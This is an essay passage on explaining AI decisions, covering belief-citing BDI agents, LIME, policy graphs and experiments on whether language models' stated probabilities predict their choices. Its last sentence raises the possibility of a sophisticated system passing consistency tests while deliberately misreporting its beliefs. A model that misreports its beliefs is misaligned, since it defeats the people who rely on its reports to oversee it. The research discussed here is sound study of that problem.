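In *Ex-Plan*, Davies and Esfandiari describe a household robot whose owner asks for a beer. The robot has two plans for when it is at the fridge: one is to take a beer if it believes there is beer inside, and the other is to order more if it lacks that belief. The robot reaches the fridge, deletes its belief that beer is available and places an order. The owner asks why it ordered beer instead of getting one from the fridge. The explanation program compares the two plans, finds that only the first requires beer in the fridge, and searches back through the log for when the robot deleted its belief that beer was available.

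An engineer can verify that the robot ordered beer because it believed there was none in the fridge. The robot's program used this belief to select a plan, and if the belief had been different, the robot would have taken a beer from the fridge. The explanation stays true even if the camera missed a bottle behind the milk, since a false belief can still be the robot's reason. It also lets the owner correct the mistake by pointing out the bottle.

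### From a question to an answer

Winikoff, Sidorenko and colleagues, in *Why Bad Coffee?* (2022), developed a general method for agents to answer "why did you do X?" using the three kinds of reason in Malle's theory: beliefs, desires and valuings. Ordinary BDI agents have nothing corresponding to valuings, so the researchers added a ranking of options, following the model of value-based choice in *No Pizza for You* (Cranefield, Winikoff and colleagues, 2017).

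Their example is Jo, an academic visiting another university, who wants coffee and can get it in three places:

| Source | Condition | Quality | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | A staff card is available | Bad | None |
| Ann's office | Ann is in | Good | None |
| Shop | Jo has money | Very good | High |

Designers arrange this information in a goal tree. The goal of getting coffee is at the top, with the three options as branches. Each option branches into the steps it requires. For the shop, these are going there, paying and getting the coffee. Each step can have effects, as well as preconditions that must hold before the agent can take it. The designers also label each option with its quality, cost and distance, and say which matter most. Jo cares most about getting real coffee instead of the "coffee-like" kitchen product, then about saving money, and then about distance.

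Suppose that Ann is out, a staff card is available, and Jo has money and goes to the shop. Someone asks, "Why did you pay at the shop?" The program assembles its answer from the tree and a record of Jo's actions:

1. It checks that Jo did pay. If not, the question has no answer.
2. It looks up the precondition for paying, which is that Jo had money.
3. It finds the point in the tree where Jo had to choose between the three sources. It cites the condition that made the shop possible (money again) and the failed condition that ruled out the office, which is that Ann was not there.
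4. The kitchen was also possible, so it adds a valuing: Jo preferred shop coffee to kitchen coffee.
5. It looks for later steps that depended on the payment, and adds that Jo had to pay in order to get the coffee.
6. It adds the goal of getting coffee from the shop. It leaves out the broader goal of getting coffee, which would tell the listener less.

The full answer is that Jo had money, Ann was out, and Jo preferred shop coffee to kitchen coffee, wanted coffee from the shop and had to pay for it. Under a further rule, the answer would also include any failed attempt, such as if Jo had set off for Ann's office and found that Ann had just left for a meeting.

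### Whether the cited belief made the difference

Everything in Jo's answer is true, but these rules can also cite a belief that had no effect on the choice. Ann's absence affected Jo's choice, because Ann's coffee is real and free, and Jo would have chosen it over the shop's. An agent that wanted the best coffee at any price would have gone to the shop even if Ann had been in. The program would still mention her absence, because it collects the failed condition of every unavailable option. An engineer could discover that her absence made no difference by running the agent again with Ann in her office.

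Valuings raise a similar problem. Winikoff (2026) uses a later version of the method in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* to infer that an agent valued the option it chose more than the others available. This is correct if the agent ranks its options before choosing, but if it picked one at random, "I preferred the shop" would only restate the choice. Winikoff does leave valuings out when the agent takes the first available option from a fixed list, since that choice involves no preference.

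The original goal tree also does not record time, although an agent may carry out the same plan many times with different beliefs. *AgentSpeaX*, by Winikoff, Daoui and colleagues, therefore computes explanations from a time-stamped log. If someone asks a cleaning robot why it picked something up at a certain moment, the robot can then cite what it believed at that moment.

A BDI agent can explain its decisions truthfully by citing its beliefs if the program records which beliefs it consulted and the cited belief would have changed the choice had it been different. Such an explanation does not need a separate model that imitates the agent, so it avoids the main weakness of post hoc explanations.

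### What people thought of the explanations

Winikoff and colleagues asked 109 people recruited online to rank five explanations of what the coffee agent did. People preferred explanations that combined beliefs with valuings, or made a specific comparison such as "this coffee is better than the kitchen and cheaper than in the shop". They ranked these above explanations that gave only beliefs, or a goal and the beliefs that made the action possible. A vague valuing, "This is the best possible coffee available", generally ranked lowest.

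*Evaluating a Mechanism for Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour* (Winikoff and Sidorenko, 2023) reports a second survey, about a phone assistant that unexpectedly buys its user a bus ticket home. People again ranked five explanations, and the one combining beliefs and valuings came first. Including a valuing multiplied the odds that people would prefer an explanation by about 11. Beliefs roughly doubled the odds, and desires raised them by 72 per cent. Statements of the form "I did this in order to do that" lowered the odds by 69 per cent, but only the longest explanation contained one, so people may have disliked its length instead.

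These results suggest that listeners want to know why the agent rejected the alternatives. The belief that money was available explains how the assistant could buy a ticket, but the user usually walks or cycles and wants to know why the assistant chose the bus this time.

People also prefer explanations that cite only the relevant beliefs. Wang and colleagues asked 33 people from universities to rate explanations of a kitchen robot's actions, such as opening the dishwasher before collecting the cups. On a scale from 1 to 5, explanations that gave the key circumstances behind the action (such as that the robot cannot open the dishwasher with its hands full) averaged 4.38. Longer lists of the robot's current beliefs averaged 3.88, and its high-level goal alone averaged 1.59. The goal probably scored low because the user had given the robot the task and already knew its purpose.

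Winikoff's later method shortens explanations by taking into account what the listener expected the agent to do instead. If the coffee agent fetches its own staff card, a full answer to "why?" can contain six items, including Ann's absence and a preference for kitchen coffee over shop coffee. The answer to "why your own card instead of a colleague's?" contains only two, that the agent had its own card and that it preferred to use that one.

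He tested both kinds of answer with 104 people, who read about a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone. Some received full explanations, some received the shorter contrastive ones and some received none. Contrastive explanations produced more trust than full ones, but neither produced significantly more trust than no explanation. In two of the six scenarios, people who read a full explanation were less confident that the system had acted correctly than people who received none. In some scenarios, though, people preferred the full explanation. In one of these, the contrastive explanation covered why the robot turned the pancake with a spatula instead of tossing it, but left out that the pancake was ready to turn. Perhaps few readers had wondered why the robot didn't toss it.

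None of these studies tested whether a true explanation helped people predict the agent's next choice, although BDI agents would suit such an experiment well.

### What the designers put in

A BDI agent can cite only what its designers allowed it to represent. In most such systems, the designers also write the plans in advance. Noise cannot be the coffee agent's reason for avoiding the shop unless somebody has given the agent a way to represent noise. A bank that built a loan system this way would have to write out the conditions for refusing an applicant, and the system might predict defaults less accurately than a trained network.

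The designers also choose the names of the beliefs. Suppose the coffee agent stores "AnnInOffice" whenever a sensor detects that Ann's door is open. It will report a belief about Ann, although it is only responding to a door. If a programmer renamed the symbol to "DoorOpen", every explanation that used it would change, but the agent would behave as before. The log shows which symbol determined the choice. Checking whether the symbol's name is accurate requires examining what causes the agent to store it and what the agent does with it.

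Even a well-named symbol may not count as a belief. In *Taking the Intentional Stance Seriously, or “Intending” to Improve Cognitive Systems*, Bridewell argues that the meaning of words such as "belief" in BDI systems is "not nearly as rich" as their everyday meaning. For example, someone who believes that a toaster is plugged in will be surprised if the bread stays cold. A programmer could reproduce this by linking a stored statement to an expectation and a "surprise" signal. Bridewell thinks it would be premature to say that the program had a belief, because a person's belief also comes with a degree of conviction, can affect her mood and gives her grounds for other beliefs.

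He makes the same point about intention. A data structure labelled "intention" may have none of the effects of a person's intention. Someone who intends to buy bread this afternoon can already plan to have a sandwich tomorrow. If she finds the road to the bakery closed, we expect her to look for another way. She also knows what she is trying to do while she does it.

How serious this is depends on one's theory of belief. The robot's symbol for beer meets much of what representationalists require, because it is an internal item that stands for a state of affairs and guides action. A dispositionalist will point out that the belief affects only a few plans about fetching and ordering, and does not lead the robot to expect its owner to be disappointed. The belief is enough to explain why the robot ordered beer, but a listener who hears "I believed" may expect the robot to draw conclusions it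 cannot.

### Adding a language model

Language models could make BDI agents less rigid, because the models can handle ordinary sentences and write new beliefs and plans. *Let Me Talk to You!* (Gatti, Mascardi and Ferrando, 2025) uses a language model only to translate between English and a BDI agent's formal messages, and the agent still makes the decisions.

They tested the translation from English on sentences from ten domains, using several small models. On average, the models identified whether a sentence was a statement or a type of question 63.6 per cent of the time, but got the exact content right only 25.2 per cent of the time. The best results were above 90 per cent and 45 per cent respectively. Some errors were minor, such as a wrong capital letter, and larger models might well do better. But if the system misreads a question, it can give a true answer about the wrong decision.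 *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) still regards the combination as promising, but warns that guarantees that hold for a formal model can fail when the system misinterprets language.

*A Self-Aware BDI Agent for LLM-Driven Reasoning* (Lawton, Sacharny and Henderson, 2026) gives the language model a much larger role. The agent writes its own beliefs, intentions and plans. When asked how long the marathon runner Eliud Kipchoge would take to run to the Moon, it notes that the task requires computing a ratio, then looks for a suitable plan or writes one. With a small model, it answered 9.4 per cent of 53 test questions correctly in a single pass, and 13.2 per cent when it could revise its plans over several rounds after wrong answers. Lawton and colleagues did not test the agent's explanations.

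Their design loses part of what makes BDI explanations trustworthy. In an ordinary BDI agent, a program checks each plan's condition against the stored beliefs. In their design, the language model reads the beliefs and the plan library and chooses a plan that fits. The log records which beliefs the model was given but not which of them, if any, led to its choice. Some steps remain easy to explain because ordinary code carries them out. For instance, the agent can stop when a simple check finds a final answer among its stored beliefs.

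A log can still be useful when an agent has no explicit beliefs. In *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces*, Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues (2026) divide a user's request into separate requirements and examine what a language-model agent does about each. If an agent books a hotel for someone travelling with a dog, the method checks whether the agent acted as if the hotel accepted dogs and whether anything in the log supports that. Human and automated evaluators judged the resulting explanations more complete and more faithful to the log than those a language model gave when simply asked to explain it. But the method infers the agent's commitment from its next action, so it can show that the agent acted as if the hotel accepted dogs, not whether the agent believed this or never considered the question.

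## Reading beliefs off an opaque model

The household robot's log contains the belief that made it order beer. No one designed any part of a trained network to be a belief, so anyone who wants to cite one of the network's beliefs has to infer it. The most widely used tools do this by observing the network's outputs for many different inputs.

### What is hidden and what is not

Zerilli distinguishes three grades of access to a system. A system is tractable if it consists of definite calculations that a computer can carry out. It is intelligible if an expert can also inspect it piece by piece and see what each piece contributes. It is fathomable if a person can take in the whole system at once and work through every step in a reasonable time.

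A formula that adds three points for each missed payment and subtracts two for each year at the same address is tractable, intelligible and fathomable. A list of 400 such rules is still intelligible, since an expert can read each one separately, but it is too long to be fathomable. A deep network is tractable but neither intelligible nor fathomable. As Páez explains in *Axe the X in XAI*, doubling an input to a linear system doubles its effect regardless of the other inputs, whereas in a nonlinear system the effect depends on all the others. So a single weight in a network has no fixed contribution.

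Páez also argues that nobody can verify a network's weights, because many different settings give equally accurate predictions. That is a good reason not to guess the weights from the predictions, but the bank can read them in the model's file. The point matters more for beliefs, because a tool that uses only outputs will ascribe the same beliefs to two networks that give the same outputs from different weights.

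### How LIME finds what mattered

The best-known tool of this kind is LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed to explain single predictions by any classifier. It needs only the ability to send inputs to the model and read the outputs. Suppose a network reads a loan applicant's letter and estimates a 70 per cent chance of default. LIME then works as follows:

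1. It divides the input into parts that people recognise, such as words in a text or patches of similar pixels in an image.
2. It makes thousands of altered copies, each with a random selection of parts removed.
3. It runs the original model on every copy and records the output.
4. It gives more weight to copies that are closer to the original.
5. It fits a simple formula to these outputs. The formula gives points to a few of the parts and adds up the points of those present.

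The explanation consists of the points given to each word. If removing "freelance" usually lowers the estimate by about 20 percentage points, regardless of which other words are also removed, "freelance" gets about +0.2.

In symbols, *f* is the original model, *x* is the input and *g* is a candidate for the simple model. LIME looks for the *g* that minimises error plus complexity:

ξ(x) = argmin over g of [ L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g) ]

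The error L is a weighted sum over the altered copies:

L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))², where πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

Here *z* is an altered copy, *z′* lists which parts the copy still has, and D is the copy's distance from the original. The user chooses σ, which sets the size of the neighbourhood. A copy at distance σ has a weight of 0.37, and one at twice that distance has a weight of 0.02. The complexity term Ω rules out any formula that uses more than a chosen number of parts.

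To check whether LIME finds the right factors, Ribeiro and colleagues trained classifiers of book and DVD reviews that were simple enough for them to know which words mattered. No classifier used more than ten words for any review, and LIME recovered over 90 per cent of these on average. This is good evidence because the researchers could check LIME's explanations against the true answer. But the classifiers and the explanations both relied on the presence or absence of words. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that LIME would fail on a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", because an explanation based on patches of the image cannot express the colour of the whole picture. A loan network that responded to the rhythm of someone's deposits could cause the same problem, because the rhythm depends on many deposits together.

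### From patches of snow to a belief about wolves

Ribeiro and colleagues also deliberately built a classifier with the flaw that Demichelis describes. To teach it to tell wolves from huskies, they used only 20 photographs, in which the wolves had snow behind them and the huskies did not. The classifier was a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability. Only its input features came from a deep network, although Zerilli describes it as a deep learning model. On 60 further photographs, the classifier answered "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

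They then showed ten of the classifier's answers to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. It had got two wrong, calling a husky in snow a wolf and a wolf without snow a husky. Ten students trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned the snow or background as something it might be using. After seeing which patches LIME highlighted, only three trusted it and 25 mentioned the snow. There was no comparison group, so some students might have noticed the snow on a second look anyway, but the change is large.

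Zerilli restates the finding as the classifier's reasoning, which begins "I believe that snow in an image indicates a wolf". LIME outputs only scores for patches of one photograph. A person recognises the patches as snow, assumes that the classifier responded to them because they were snow, extends this to other photographs and calls the resulting rule a belief.

Each step could go wrong. The classifier's behaviour suggests that a light background may have been enough for it to call an animal a wolf. If so, it would also call a husky on a pale carpet a wolf, but anyone who thought it believed that snow means wolf would predict that it wouldn't. This mistake hardly matters for Zerilli's purpose, because neither snow nor a pale carpet is a good reason to call an animal a wolf. It would matter to someone who tried to fix the classifier by removing the snowy pictures.

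### Two applicants and two opposite beliefs

Even when LIME identifies the right factor, the belief may not hold for the next case. Suppose a lender's model uses this formula, with income and debt both on a scale from 0 to 1:

Risk = 0.5 + 2 × (income − 0.5) × (debt − 0.5)

Ana has an income of 0.8 and Ben has an income of 0.2. Both have a debt of 0.5, and the model gives both a risk of 0.5. If Ana's debt rises to 0.6, her risk becomes 0.5 + 2 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.56. If Ben's debt rises by the same amount, his risk falls to 0.44. A tool that works like LIME, but nudges numbers instead of removing words, will find a slope of +0.6 on debt for Ana and −0.6 for Ben. If we translate these slopes into beliefs, the model believes that debt makes default more likely in Ana's case and less likely in Ben's.

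Zerilli allows in a footnote that beliefs which explain one decision may contradict the system's wider beliefs. But each sentence gives the wrong prediction for the other applicant, so neither is a good account of what this model believes about debt. A larger neighbourhood makes the problem worse. If the altered copies cover all incomes and debts evenly, the positive and negative slopes cancel and the fitted slope is zero. The tool's output then suggests that the model considers debt irrelevant, although only the user's choice of σ has changed.

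A better candidate is the belief that debt is a bad sign when income is above 0.5 and a good sign when it is below. This predicts both cases. A human lender might even believe it, reasoning that a poor applicant with existing loans must have passed another lender's checks. But to find this belief, an analyst would have to compare explanations for many applicants and think to sort them by income. A model with 80 inputs has 3,160 pairs that might interact like this, as well as larger combinations.

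The explanation Ben received is still a fine causal explanation of his result, since slightly more debt would have lowered his score. But calling it a belief adds a false expectation about how the model will treat other people.

### Proxies and misleading correlations

Zerilli discusses an explanation that cites race, although the model used only age and criminal history. A tool that alters the model's own inputs could not produce this explanation, because race is not one of them. An auditor could produce it by collecting the model's scores, adding each prisoner's race from other records and fitting a simple rule to the combined table. The rule "members of this group are high-risk" might match most of the scores, but the model would always give the same score to two prisoners of different races with the same age and criminal history.

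Zerilli values such an explanation because it shows that age and criminal history are correlated with race, partly because of discrimination. This is a good reason to tell a court that the scores disadvantage one group more than others. The auditor can report that without attributing beliefs about the group to the model.

A network could also combine postcodes, schools and first names into something that closely tracks race, even if race was not an input. It might then represent race. The auditor's table could not show whether it did, and changing one input at a time might not either. Researchers would have to examine the network's internal activity, for instance with probes.

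A tool can identify the right factor without settling which belief to attribute to the model. For the hospital model that linked asthma with recovery from pneumonia, LIME would correctly show that asthma lowers the estimated risk. But this fits both a false belief, that asthma protects people from pneumonia, and a true one, that patients with asthma usually recover under the care these hospitals give them. If the model only outputs a risk and receives no information about treatment, no change to its inputs can distinguish the two beliefs, so it is safer to say only that the model gives patients with asthma a lower risk.

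### Agents that act over time

An agent that takes many steps provides more evidence than a model that outputs one score, because observers can see what its actions lead to. In *Policy Graphs and Intention*, Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues (2025) use this evidence to ascribe intentions to agents whose workings they cannot inspect. They tested their method on a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two agents put onions in a pot, wait for the soup and deliver it. Most of the agents had learned to play by trial and error.

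The researchers first reduced each moment of the game to a short description, such as "holding a dish, soup ready". They then recorded 1,500 games and used counts from them to estimate how often an agent takes action *a* in state *s*, written P(a | s), and how often that leads to state *s′*, written P(s′ | a, s). The resulting network of states and actions is called a policy graph.

People then propose desires for the agent. Each desire consists of a set of states and an action to perform in them. For delivering soup, the states are those in which the agent holds soup and faces the serving counter, and the action is to hand it over. The agent's intention to fulfil desire *d* from state *s* is the probability that it will end up doing so:

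I_d(s) = Σ P(path) × P(desired action | last state of the path)

The sum covers every path from *s* to a state where the agent could fulfil the desire. Suppose an agent holding a dish is standing by a finished soup. It scoops up the soup 60 per cent of the time and delivers it after 90 per cent of those scoops. If it never delivers otherwise, its intention to deliver is 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54.

The user sets a threshold below which the method ascribes no intention. The method ascribes to this agent an intention to deliver the soup at a threshold of 0.5, but not at 0.6. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues measure how much behaviour they can explain as the share of time in which the agent has an ascribed intention. They measure reliability as the average intention value during that time, which estimates how often the agent fulfils an ascribed intention. If an agent spends equal time in two states with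 intention values of 0.6 and 0.9, the reliability is 0.75. Raising the threshold improves reliability but leaves more behaviour unexplained.

With a threshold of 0.5, the method gave sensible results in a small kitchen. It showed that two agents trained together had divided the work completely, with one cooking and the other serving. An agent that moved at random scored very poorly, as it should. The result is less convincing for a kitchen divided by a counter, where one agent spent 80 per cent of its time waiting for its partner to pass onions. The method found no intentions during that time, although a cook waiting for onions still intends to make soup.

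The threshold can also determine whether the method gives any explanation. In one common state, an agent held a dish in front of a finished soup and its intention to serve was 0.505. The method's explanation for scooping up the soup is that this increases the intention to serve by 0.08. With a threshold of 0.51, it would give no explanation. The researchers looked further and found that the agent often left the serving to its partner, which was close to the plates and tended to get stuck once it had picked one up. We learn more about the agent from this than from the statement that it intended to serve.

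One reason for such trouble, according to Montese's *Explaining Agent Intentions* (2026), is that the intention value mixes how strongly an agent pursues something with how feasible it is. A value of 0.54 could belong to a half-hearted agent in an easy kitchen or a determined one in a difficult kitchen. Montese proposes also calculating the highest value the agent could reach if it always chose the best action for that desire. If the agent in the invented example always scooped up the soup, and only blocked paths prevented delivery, that maximum would be 0.9. The gap between 0.54 and 0.9 would show that the agent was often not trying.

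### Whose model the explanation describes

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that explanations of this kind must be wrong, because if a simple model matched the original perfectly, nobody would need the original. Páez, who quotes her, agrees that such substitute models are always false, but thinks they can be "true enough" for a purpose, like simplified models in science. He would judge them by whether they help people understand and predict the original.

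Explanations of single decisions do badly on this test. Páez notes that LIME can give different results when someone repeats the random sampling, and that its results for one image do not carry over to similar images. He cites a study by Alqaraawi and colleagues in which maps of important pixels helped people very little in predicting an image classifier's output. In another, by van der Waa and colleagues, rules helped people identify the factor behind a system's advice but not predict its advice in new situations. Zerilli also makes prediction a condition of a good explanation, so these results count against such tools by his own standard.

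Rudin's argument shows that a simplified explanation is wrong about something, but not necessarily about the point it is cited for. The formula fitted to Ben's case is wrong about Ana, but the claim that more debt would have lowered Ben's score is true of the lender's own model, and the lender can confirm it by rerunning the model. The argument is much stronger against what the explainer adds, such as the concept of snow, the size of the neighbourhood and the step from one case to a general belief.

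Policy graphs contain more of these contributions. In *Intention-aware policy graphs*, a longer study, Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues (2024) had the graph play the game by choosing actions with the frequencies it had recorded. Sometimes it scored better than the agent it was supposed to describe. They take this as a sign that the graph may have captured a different way of playing, which casts doubt on its explanations. They also point out that the method can't reveal a desire nobody has proposed. When the 2025 version of the method explains how an agent plans to achieve something, it presents the expected changes as the agent's beliefs, although they are frequencies that the observers counted.

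Montese, Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Autonomous Vehicles with Intention-aware Policy Graphs*, applied the method to 830 recorded drives of about 20 seconds each. The data did not include the colour of traffic lights, so they assumed every light was red. A car that correctly drove through a green light would therefore count as not acting on the desire to stop.

They also defined unsafe desires, such as the desire to ignore pedestrians, which a car fulfils if it travels at medium or high speed with pedestrians ahead and does not brake. But a car whose software failed to detect the pedestrians would also fit this definition. After an accident, investigators would want to know whether the software had detected them. They could not learn this from the graph, because its information about pedestrians comes from the dataset's annotations and not from the driving software.

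In *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Kästner and Crook argue that safety requires studying how a system is organised inside, much as biologists study an organism. Their example is CLIP, a model that learned to match images with text from the internet. When researchers stuck a paper label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. A tool like LIME could highlight the label, but this would not explain why the model relied on the writing instead of the fruit. The researchers examined the network and found units that respond to both images and text. Anyone who knows about these units can expect other written labels to mislead the model too.

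## Testing whether ascribed beliefs predict what language models do

Researchers can test whether a belief explains more than one of a language model's decisions by asking the model many related questions and checking whether that belief accounts for all the answers. A tool that explains one decision at a time cannot show this. According to interpretationism, the test would also settle whether the model has the belief. Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman, who defend a version of this view, say that a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if we can predict its actions well enough by supposing that it is rational and has them. The intentional stance is a strategy for making such predictions, and interpretationism adds that having a belief consists in the success of those predictions.

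If that is right, behaviour alone can show whether a system has a belief, but not if we may combine any belief with any desire. A model that refuses a loan may have believed that the applicant would default, or it may have believed that she would repay and wanted to lose her business. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) therefore let a desire depend on what the system does and how things turn out, but not on the other details of the case. Otherwise we could always credit the system with a desire to do exactly what it did, and its beliefs would be irrelevant.

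### One number behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, turned this idea into an experiment on nine language models. Each case contained an unknown yes-or-no fact, and there were 500 cases in each of three domains:

- whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, given details such as age, weight and smoking;
- whether a certain player is a werewolf in Werewolf, a party game with secret roles, given the transcript of a game between language models;
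- whether people in a survey experiment would give a higher average response under one condition than under another.

The researchers asked for 16 outputs for each case. Three concerned likelihood: a probability, a choice among five probability ranges, and a rating from "very unlikely" to "very likely". The other 13 were decisions, such as whether to screen the patient. One decision came with no rule, four came with a probability threshold, four were bets, and four specified how much worse one kind of error was than the other.

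If a model acts on a belief about the patient, all 16 outputs should depend on how likely it takes the disease to be. Smolin and Wilder represent this by a latent belief *z*, a number between 0 and 1 that they infer from some of the outputs and use to predict the others. For a choice between acting (*a* = 1) and not acting (*a* = 0), they use the formula

logit Pr(a = 1 | z) = α + β · logit(z)

Here logit(*p*) is the natural logarithm of *p* / (1 − *p*). They estimate α and β separately for each of the 13 decisions. β must be positive, so a higher *z* always makes acting more likely. The model is equally likely to act or not when logit(*z*) = −α/β, and a large β makes its behavior change abruptly around that point. When the question asks for a probability, the expected answer is *z* itself, which fixes the scale.

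These restrictions make the test hard to pass, because a single number could encode any behaviour if the formulas were flexible enough. The researchers also tried a version with two latent numbers and another with more flexible curves, but neither predicted noticeably better.

### A patient with a 25 per cent risk

Suppose a model's latent belief that a patient has kidney disease is *z* = 0.25. If the model is consistent and cares only about the average result, it should decide as follows:

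| Framing | Equivalent to a 20% threshold | Equivalent to a 33.3% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 25% is above 20%: screen | 25% is below 33.3%: do not screen |
| Bet | Win 4 points if ill, lose 1 if not: 0.25 × 4 − 0.75 = +0.25, so accept | Win 2 points if ill, lose 1 if not: 0.25 × 2 − 0.75 = −0.25, so decline |
| Error costs | Missing the disease is 4 times as bad as a needless test: not screening costs 1.00 and screening 0.75, so screen | Missing it is twice as bad: not screening costs 0.50 and screening 0.75, so do not screen |

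The framings match because a bet that wins *r* points or loses one breaks even when the probability of winning, *z*, satisfies *r* × *z* = 1 − *z*. This gives *z* = 1/(1 + *r*), which is 20 per cent for *r* = 4 and 33.3 per cent for *r* = 2.

Real models switch less sharply between screening and not screening. If β is 3 and the model's switching point exactly matches the instructed threshold, the formula gives a 70 per cent chance of screening this patient at the 20 per cent threshold and a 23 per cent chance at the 33.3 per cent threshold. If β is 20, the chances are almost 100 per cent and almost zero.

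A framing effect occurs when rewording a problem changes a model's switching point. If the model with a β of 3 switched at the 20 per cent threshold when deciding whether to screen, but at 40 per cent when offered the equivalent bet, it would screen this patient 70 per cent of the time but accept the bet only 11 per cent of the time. Smolin and Wilder found such effects in the weaker models, which often required a higher probability when acting meant placing a bet. That need not be irrational, because a cautious person may dislike bets too. The effects had largely disappeared in the strongest models.

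A model with framing effects may still have something like a belief. The imagined model accepts the bet more often for patients at higher risk, so both kinds of decision reflect the same ranking of patients, even though a given number doesn't represent the same risk in both. We could still say that it screened a patient because it thought her more likely to be ill than most, but not that it put her risk at 25 per cent and applied the rule it was given.

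### How well the latent belief predicted

To test the predictions, Smolin and Wilder set aside a fifth of the cases. For each of these, they estimated *z* from the three likelihood answers and predicted the 13 decisions, then estimated *z* from the decisions and predicted the likelihood answers. One measure, concordance, is how often the predictions correctly rank two cases in which the model's outputs differed. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. Highly capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95. R², the share of the variation in the outputs that the predictions account for, was between 60 and 90 per cent for these models. Less capable models did much worse. Their decisions still tended to follow *z*, but weakly and with a lot of noise.

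The predictions also transferred to new situations. For this test, the researchers put the instructed threshold into the formula and used the same α and β for all three framings. They fitted the formula on two framings and predicted the third, fitted it on two domains and predicted the third, and then changed framing and domain together. For the most capable models, the rankings stayed close to perfect and R² was roughly 60 to 80 per cent. Weaker models lost much more accuracy. So someone who had learned how one of the most capable models decides about werewolves and surveys could predict its decisions about a kidney patient, given some of its other answers about her. This is good evidence that the latent belief is more than a summary of one task.

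Asking the model for a probability was often sufficient. For the best models, the stated probability alone achieved over 90 per cent of the predictive performance of all the answers combined, measured by how far concordance exceeded 0.5. For example, if all the answers gave a concordance of 0.90 and the stated probability gave 0.87, the share would be 0.37/0.40, or about 93 per cent. Weak models' stated probabilities predicted considerably less well.

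This counts against Byers's premise that trained systems behave too unpredictably for us to ascribe beliefs to them. But the test covers less than the broad disposition he has in mind, because every prompt names the fact in question. A doctor who suspects kidney disease will also avoid certain painkillers and ask about swollen ankles, even if nobody has mentioned kidneys. We don't yet know whether a model would do anything comparable over a long task, and Smolin and Wilder leave tasks beyond single decisions to later research.

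Further training can also make a model less coherent. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) reports that frontier models rarely contradict themselves when asked the same question several times, but models trained further on narrow material often do. A bank that adapts a general model to its own loan files therefore shouldn't assume the adapted model is as coherent as the original.

### Whether the belief belongs to the model or to one conversation

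A language model has the same weights in every conversation, but the text it works on differs. An instance is the model together with the text of one conversation. Current models write out reasoning before they answer, and the software picks each token partly at random. Two instances that start with the same patient profile can therefore reason differently and reach different conclusions.

To test this, Smolin and Wilder had two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, write five separate pieces of reasoning about each of 30 cases per domain. They then asked for a probability five times after each piece, which gave 25 answers per case. About half the variance among answers to the same case lay between the pieces of reasoning, as it would if the answers averaged 0.20 after one piece and 0.30 after another, with a typical scatter of 0.05 around each average. If the belief belonged only to the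 model, answers that followed the same reasoning would be no more alike than answers that followed different reasoning.

In a second experiment, the researchers predicted some of a model's outputs from others. The predictions were generally better when all the outputs followed the same piece of reasoning, but outputs that followed different reasoning about the same case were usually still informative. So the weights give instances of the model a shared tendency to believe certain things, and each instance also forms a more specific belief as it reasons.

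Suppose a loan applicant asks the bank what its model believed when it refused her. If the bank asks the model in a new conversation how risky she is, it will learn what the model tends to believe about people like her. The instance that refused her may have reached a different view, so the bank should ask in the original conversation. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) gives another reason to ask there. It found that probabilities collected from separate conversations often break the rules of probability, for example by not adding up to one, while stronger models mostly follow them within a single dialogue.

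### When stated beliefs and actions come apart

Earlier experiments were less encouraging. In *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) asked seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, for the probabilities of future events, then invited them to bet on those events at a prediction market's odds. A model that gives an event a 60 per cent chance should bet against it if the market gives it 70 per cent. The model might reasonably raise its estimate towards 70 per cent after seeing the market's, but not past it, so it should still bet against the event. No model bet in line with its stated probabilities more than 79 per cent of the time, and some did so less than half the time.

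When Pal and colleagues changed the rule for how much the models should value their winnings, the models mostly kept betting on the same side, so something stable other than the stated probability guided the bets. Perhaps the models backed whichever outcome they thought more likely and ignored the odds, although most of them could bet correctly on simple cases such as a coin toss. All seven models are now old. In the strongest models that Smolin and Wilder tested, bets and stated thresholds led to much the same decisions.

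Yamin and colleagues developed a test that does not depend on the model's preferences. Suppose a model states a 30 per cent risk of heart disease for each of 100 patients and diagnoses the disease in half of them. If the stated risk reflects all the information the model has about their condition, the patients it diagnosed should be no more likely to have the disease than the others. If they are more likely to have it, the model's decisions used information that the stated risk left out.

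The researchers applied this test to GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout on four medical tasks. All 16 combinations failed. To measure how much information the stated probability left out, the researchers predicted each patient's true condition from that probability alone and then from the probability and the decision together. Adding the decision reduced the error by about 5 or 6 per cent on average for GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1, and by 15 per cent for Llama. Some of this reduction may come from differences between instances of the same model, because the researchers asked for the probability and the decision in separate conversations.

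The researchers also checked whether the models shifted towards decisions better suited to sick patients when they stated a higher risk. They clearly did in nine of the 16 combinations, and only one combination clearly violated this condition. Passing both tests would show only that a model's decisions are compatible with the belief it reports. Yamin and colleagues point out that a sophisticated system could pass while deliberately misreporting what it believes.

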